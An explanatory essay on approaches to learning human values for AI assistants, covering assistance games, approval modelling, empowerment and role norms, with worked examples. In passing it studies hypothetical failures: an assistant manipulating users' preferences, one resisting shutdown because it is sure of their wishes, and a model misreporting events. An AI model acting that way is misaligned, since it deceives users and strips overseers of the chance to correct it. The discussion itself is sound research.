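The researchers could score every block in training because they had the blueprint, and nothing the assistant did could change it. But someone who asks a language model for help with a wedding speech may not know what she wants until she has seen a draft. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences "are not merely revealed through interaction; they are constructed through it". If so, an assistant that aims to satisfy the user's final preferences could succeed by persuading her to want something easy to provide.

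Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which messages would be the moves and a large collection of task descriptions would replace the blueprints. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. This plan uses a next-token predictor for a task that suits it, predicting how people talk. But somebody still has to choose the tasks and the judge's standards, and a simulated user who wants exactly what her task description says has a fully specified goal, which real users often lack.

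### If the model of the person is slightly wrong

Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a description of what we want from a machine but has several doubts about building them. One doubt concerns the observation model, the assistant's account of how a person's wants show up in what she does and says. If that model is slightly wrong, the assistant may infer a slightly wrong reward function, and a very powerful system pursuing it could still cause a catastrophe.

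The problem is worse when people want to turn the assistant off, because an assistant that is sure it knows what they want may not let them. Shah doesn't object to this if the assistant is right. Similarly, parents who care about a toddler don't kill themselves because the toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead. But if the assistant is wrong, people have lost their chance to correct it.

Shah isn't convinced that small errors would be so disastrous. An observation model would have to be badly wrong for an assistant to conclude that people don't mind being murdered, when there is so much evidence that they do. One reply is that this depends on the kind of evidence. Hardly anyone will spend today bringing about a utopia, so an assistant that learned only from actions, using the Boltzmann model, might infer that nobody wants one. Shah agrees that such an assistant would do badly, but points out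 that a realistic one would also learn from what people say, and people can say they would hate to be enslaved.

This seems right, and it is a good argument for using text. Anybody could reject the implausible rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorem allows, if asked. We would still need assumptions about when people mean what they say, but their statements can rule out large mistakes.

Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games is that the theory calls for an explicit probability distribution over reward functions, and deep learning gives designers no obvious way to install one. Training finds a network that behaves well on the training examples, but only some of the many networks that would do so keep track of what the user might want. AssistanceZero partly addresses this problem, because one of its outputs is an explicit distribution over houses. A house is a list of blocks,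 so the network can guess each block separately, but nobody has a similar list of the things a person might want from a conversation.

### Learning probability and approval separately

Another proposal changes what the network learns from text. It would have developers train two models, one for how likely a text is and one for how good it is, because a base model's probabilities can't tell these apart. The idea comes from a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which every event has a probability $P$ and an expected utility $U$. Their product is

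$$S(x) = P(x)\,U(x)$$

If two events can't both happen, the value of $S$ for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate values, as with probabilities. As long as utilities are positive, a network could therefore learn $S$ in much the same way as another network learns $P$, and dividing one by the other would give the utility:

$$U(x) = \frac{S(x)}{P(x)}$$

In the simplest case, $U$ is the chance that a rater approves of a text, so $S$ is the probability that somebody writes the text and a rater approves of it. Suppose a forum user announces that he has failed his driving test again.

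| Reply | Share of replies | Share both written and approved | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, first wording | 0.02 | 0.018 | 90% |
| Encouragement, second wording | 0.08 | 0.064 | 80% |
| Encouragement, either wording | 0.10 | 0.082 | 82% |
| A joke about his driving | 0.30 | 0.060 | 20% |

The joke is three times as common as encouragement, but raters approve of it much less. The third row combines the two wordings, so the method can score an idea, not just a particular string of words. This was difficult with rewards based on log-probabilities.

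The proposal still aims, like the theory, to recover a score for outcomes, but it no longer treats the writers as choosers. Writers supply only the probabilities, and raters supply the approval. The ratio is closely related to the log-ratio rewards from preference training. If $U$ is $\exp(r/\beta)$, then $S$, rescaled to add up to 1, is exactly the model that preference training aims for. But both networks would develop during pre-training, whereas preference training adds approval as a late adjustment to a network built for prediction.

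The evidence for this is indirect. The very small model that read sentences marked "good" or "bad" kept what people write separate from what a classifier approves of, within a single network. The creative-writing experiment is less encouraging, because training only on the difference between the specialist and the generalist made the writing worse. To account for this, the proposal also penalises text that differs too much from what a base model would write.

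The penalty matters because ratios are unreliable for rare text, such as the junk tokens that neither Llama nor Gemma would generate. A mistake that raised a rare text's estimated approval from 20% to 90% would be hard to spot, and training would push the model toward text with such errors.

A harder problem is that raters can approve of a text without approving of what it describes. An accurate report of a terrible flood can be excellent. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is about events, whereas raters judge texts. A model that learned to prefer texts about good events might falsely report that the flood never happened.

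### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant may be able to help somebody without knowing what she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues proposed in *AvE* (2020) that it could instead increase her empowerment, which is her ability to affect her surroundings.

A woman is in a corridor with a locked door at each end, so she stays there whatever she does. If a robot unlocks both doors, her next action determines which room she ends up in. The robot has helped her without knowing which room she prefers.

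Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure empowerment by the mutual information between her action $a$ and a later state of the world $s^+$, given the present state $s$:

$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

This quantity is zero if her action makes no difference to what happens. It is log 2, or one bit, if both doors are unlocked and she is equally likely to use either. The assistant's reward is the sum of this quantity over time, with later steps counting for less. Networks estimate the two probabilities by learning to match situations and actions with the states that followed them.

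This method drops the reward function and the need for a model of how reward produces choice. It still requires a chooser whose actions the assistant can observe. The measure depends on how she actually behaves. If she always takes the left door, her action adds no information about where she will end up, so the assistant gets no credit for unlocking that door. The method makes most sense when different people, or the same person on different days, want different things.

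Myers and colleagues prove that empowerment can stand in for reward under certain conditions:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the total empowerment, $J$ is the average reward the person gets across all the goals she might have, and $\beta$ is her rationality parameter. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on her average reward. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that people can eventually reach any state, and that their rewards are spread evenly over all states. It also assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model, so the guarantee depends on this model even though the method doesn't use it. The even spread is unrealistic for text, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, which people want less often than coherent text.

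In experiments, a simulated cook and an assistant shared a kitchen in the video game Overcooked. The table gives their scores in three kitchen layouts.

| Assistant | Asymmetric advantages | Coordination ring | Cramped room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases the cook's empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers a reward from learned action values | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

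Inferring a reward was no better than acting at random in two of the kitchens and much worse in the third. The experiment tested only one method of reward inference, and no real people took part.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code to programmers. A programmer typing something predictable isn't exercising much choice, so the assistant should type it for her and stop when she has a choice to make. The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the rest of the text is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest stretch of that text whose probability stays above a threshold.

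Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Their running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. This use of next-token probabilities is very different from the endogenous reward. Here, a high probability means only that the programmer's own wishes probably have little to do with the text, not that the text is good.

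In tests where a simulated programmer used an assistant based on a small Llama model, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the trained assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants | 78% | 22% |
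| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The result is encouraging for a method that needs no ratings. But the trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some of its advantage may come from interrupting less. All the tasks were competition-style programming problems, and another language model, rather than people, wrote the programs used for training.

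The threshold is also only a rough measure of choice. Ellis and colleagues show that unpredictability sets an upper limit on empowerment, so by their definition a predictable word can't carry much empowerment. An unpredictable word may not carry much either. For example, a telephone number is hard to predict, but people don't deliberate over it. In ordinary life, predictable words can still matter a great deal, such as a signature on a consent form that nearly everyone signs.

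Having more options can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. A machine that protected their options would discourage them from having the child. The researchers also note that reversing one sign would turn the method into a tool for disempowering people, such as political opponents.

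### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger change, to stop treating preferences as the target. The usual view, which the paper calls preferentist, is that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational machines should do so too, and that a machine is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

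They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way to trade one value against another. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may think neither is better without being indifferent, which a single score can't represent. Preferences also change, and the later ones may not be any better informed. If an assistant serves someone for years, it isn't clear which of her preferences it should satisfy.

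A score works well enough in a narrow setting, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality. Problems arise when a system adds up scores across settings. Suppose an assistant scores 0.9 on average for summarising an article and 0.4 for helping with a family dispute. If it maximises its total, it has an incentive to steer users towards asking for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that have preferences within each task but none about which tasks people give them, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

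They propose replacing preferences with the norms that suit a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It respects her values, lets them change without manipulating them, and won't harm other people for her.

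They argue that preference training already works this way. A rater who marks one response as less harmful than another is judging how well each meets a standard, not reporting which she would enjoy more, so her choices are data about that standard. This view fits the way developers write guidelines for raters. It also solves a puzzle about who the chooser is, because on this view the training was never meant to recover the raters' own wants.

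A theory of value learning for language models would also have to change how it combines many people's judgements. Even if most users said they would enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will teach the model that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. They think people can more realistically agree on a limited set of rules than on a single ranking of every outcome. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the programme from AI systems to institutions.

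A machine must still learn the norms from somewhere, and the evidence is again people's judgements and behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a podcast episode with Zhi-Xuan, discusses agents that learn social norms by Bayesian rule induction. Such an agent considers many possible rules and gives more weight to those that explain what it sees people do. If nobody walks on a lawn, there may be a rule against it, or the grass may be wet. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the agent has to infer a rule instead of a reward.

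Norms are in some ways easier to learn than one person's tastes. Many people follow the same norm, so evidence about it accumulates across people. People also write norms down, argue about them in court and scold each other for breaking them, and a next-token predictor's training data includes a great deal of this.

But a written rule needs interpretation, and interpreting it well may take much the same understanding as learning people's values. Rules also assume that the people following them have human habits and limits. For example, anyone may write to their member of parliament, which works partly because nobody sends 10,000 different letters a day. An AI agent could send that many without breaking the rule. Zhi-Xuan argues that in such cases a system should stay uncertain about what a norm requires and ask people before extending it. Negotiation can also produce unfair norms, because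 60% of people might agree on one that exploits the other 40%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require that the agreement be fair, but what counts as fair is another question about values.

### What do researchers mean by value?

Two years after *Beyond Preferences* criticised the use of human preferences as the target for AI systems, they were still the usual target. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says most widely used systems rest on the assumption that behaving in line with people's preferences means behaving in line with their values.

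In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 91% didn't specify whose values they meant, and 82% used preferences in place of values. Smart and colleagues object that this turns beliefs rooted in a particular culture into choices between two options. They recommend learning from anthropology, which studies what people value in the setting where they live.

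The percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, so their sample was likely to be full of preferences. The sample also ends in 2024. Pairs of readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is not much better than chance when most of the answers are the same. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, supports the main complaint. It found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing.

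The complaint also applies to the newer proposals. A user's aims, a rater's approval, a person's range of options and the norms of a role are different targets, so a method can succeed on one and fail on another.

### One resignation letter

Suppose a user writes, "Help me with a resignation letter. They've passed me over for promotion twice and I want them to know it." Under each of the four approaches, we would look for different information in this message.

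| Approach | What it infers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aims within the conversation | Whether she wants to leave, to make a complaint or to get the promotion | Asks her, or drafts for the likeliest aim and learns from her changes |
| Separate probability and approval | What people usually write in such letters, and which letters raters approve of | Writes a courteous letter that mentions the promotions briefly |
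| Empowerment | Which parts of the letter are predictable | Fills in the greeting and opening sentence, then stops before her reasons and her last day |
| Norms of a role | What a good assistant should do for someone who is resigning | Writes the letter she asked for, suggests checking her notice period, and leaves the decision to her |

The first approach allows for the possibility that she may not want to resign. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to her wanting to leave with a complaint on record, 25% to her hoping that the threat will win her the promotion, and 15% to her being angry tonight and likely to regret it. A letter written for the most likely goal would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and sending it would be hard to undo, so it is well worth asking her a question that takes a few seconds to answer. The approach is weakest if she doesn't yet know the answer, because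 the way the assistant asks may influence what she decides.

The second approach would take into account that angry resignation letters are common and that readers seldom admire them. Raters who saw her whole message might well prefer a letter that includes the grievance, but they would still be judging what suits people who send such messages. They couldn't know that she has another job lined up and doesn't care about a reference.

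An assistant designed to increase a user's empowerment would act differently depending on how far ahead it looks. If she is writing a resignation letter, the coding assistant's method looks only at the next few words, so it would help her write and leave the important parts to her. It might also fill in "two weeks' notice" because that is the usual period in such letters, even though her contract requires a month. An assistant that measured her options over the next year could try to delay the letter because resigning would remove one of them, even if she wants to leave.

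The role-based approach handles the decision to resign most sensibly because it leaves that decision to her. An assistant following it would also refuse to add a false accusation against her manager. Under the other approaches, it would refuse only if the user's aims, the raters or her range of options happened to count against the accusation. But what the role-based approach recommends depends on the role. A secretary would type the letter, while a union representative might tell her not to send it before she has taken legal advice. Both would be doing their jobs properly, and we can't tell from her message which of those jobs the assistant has.
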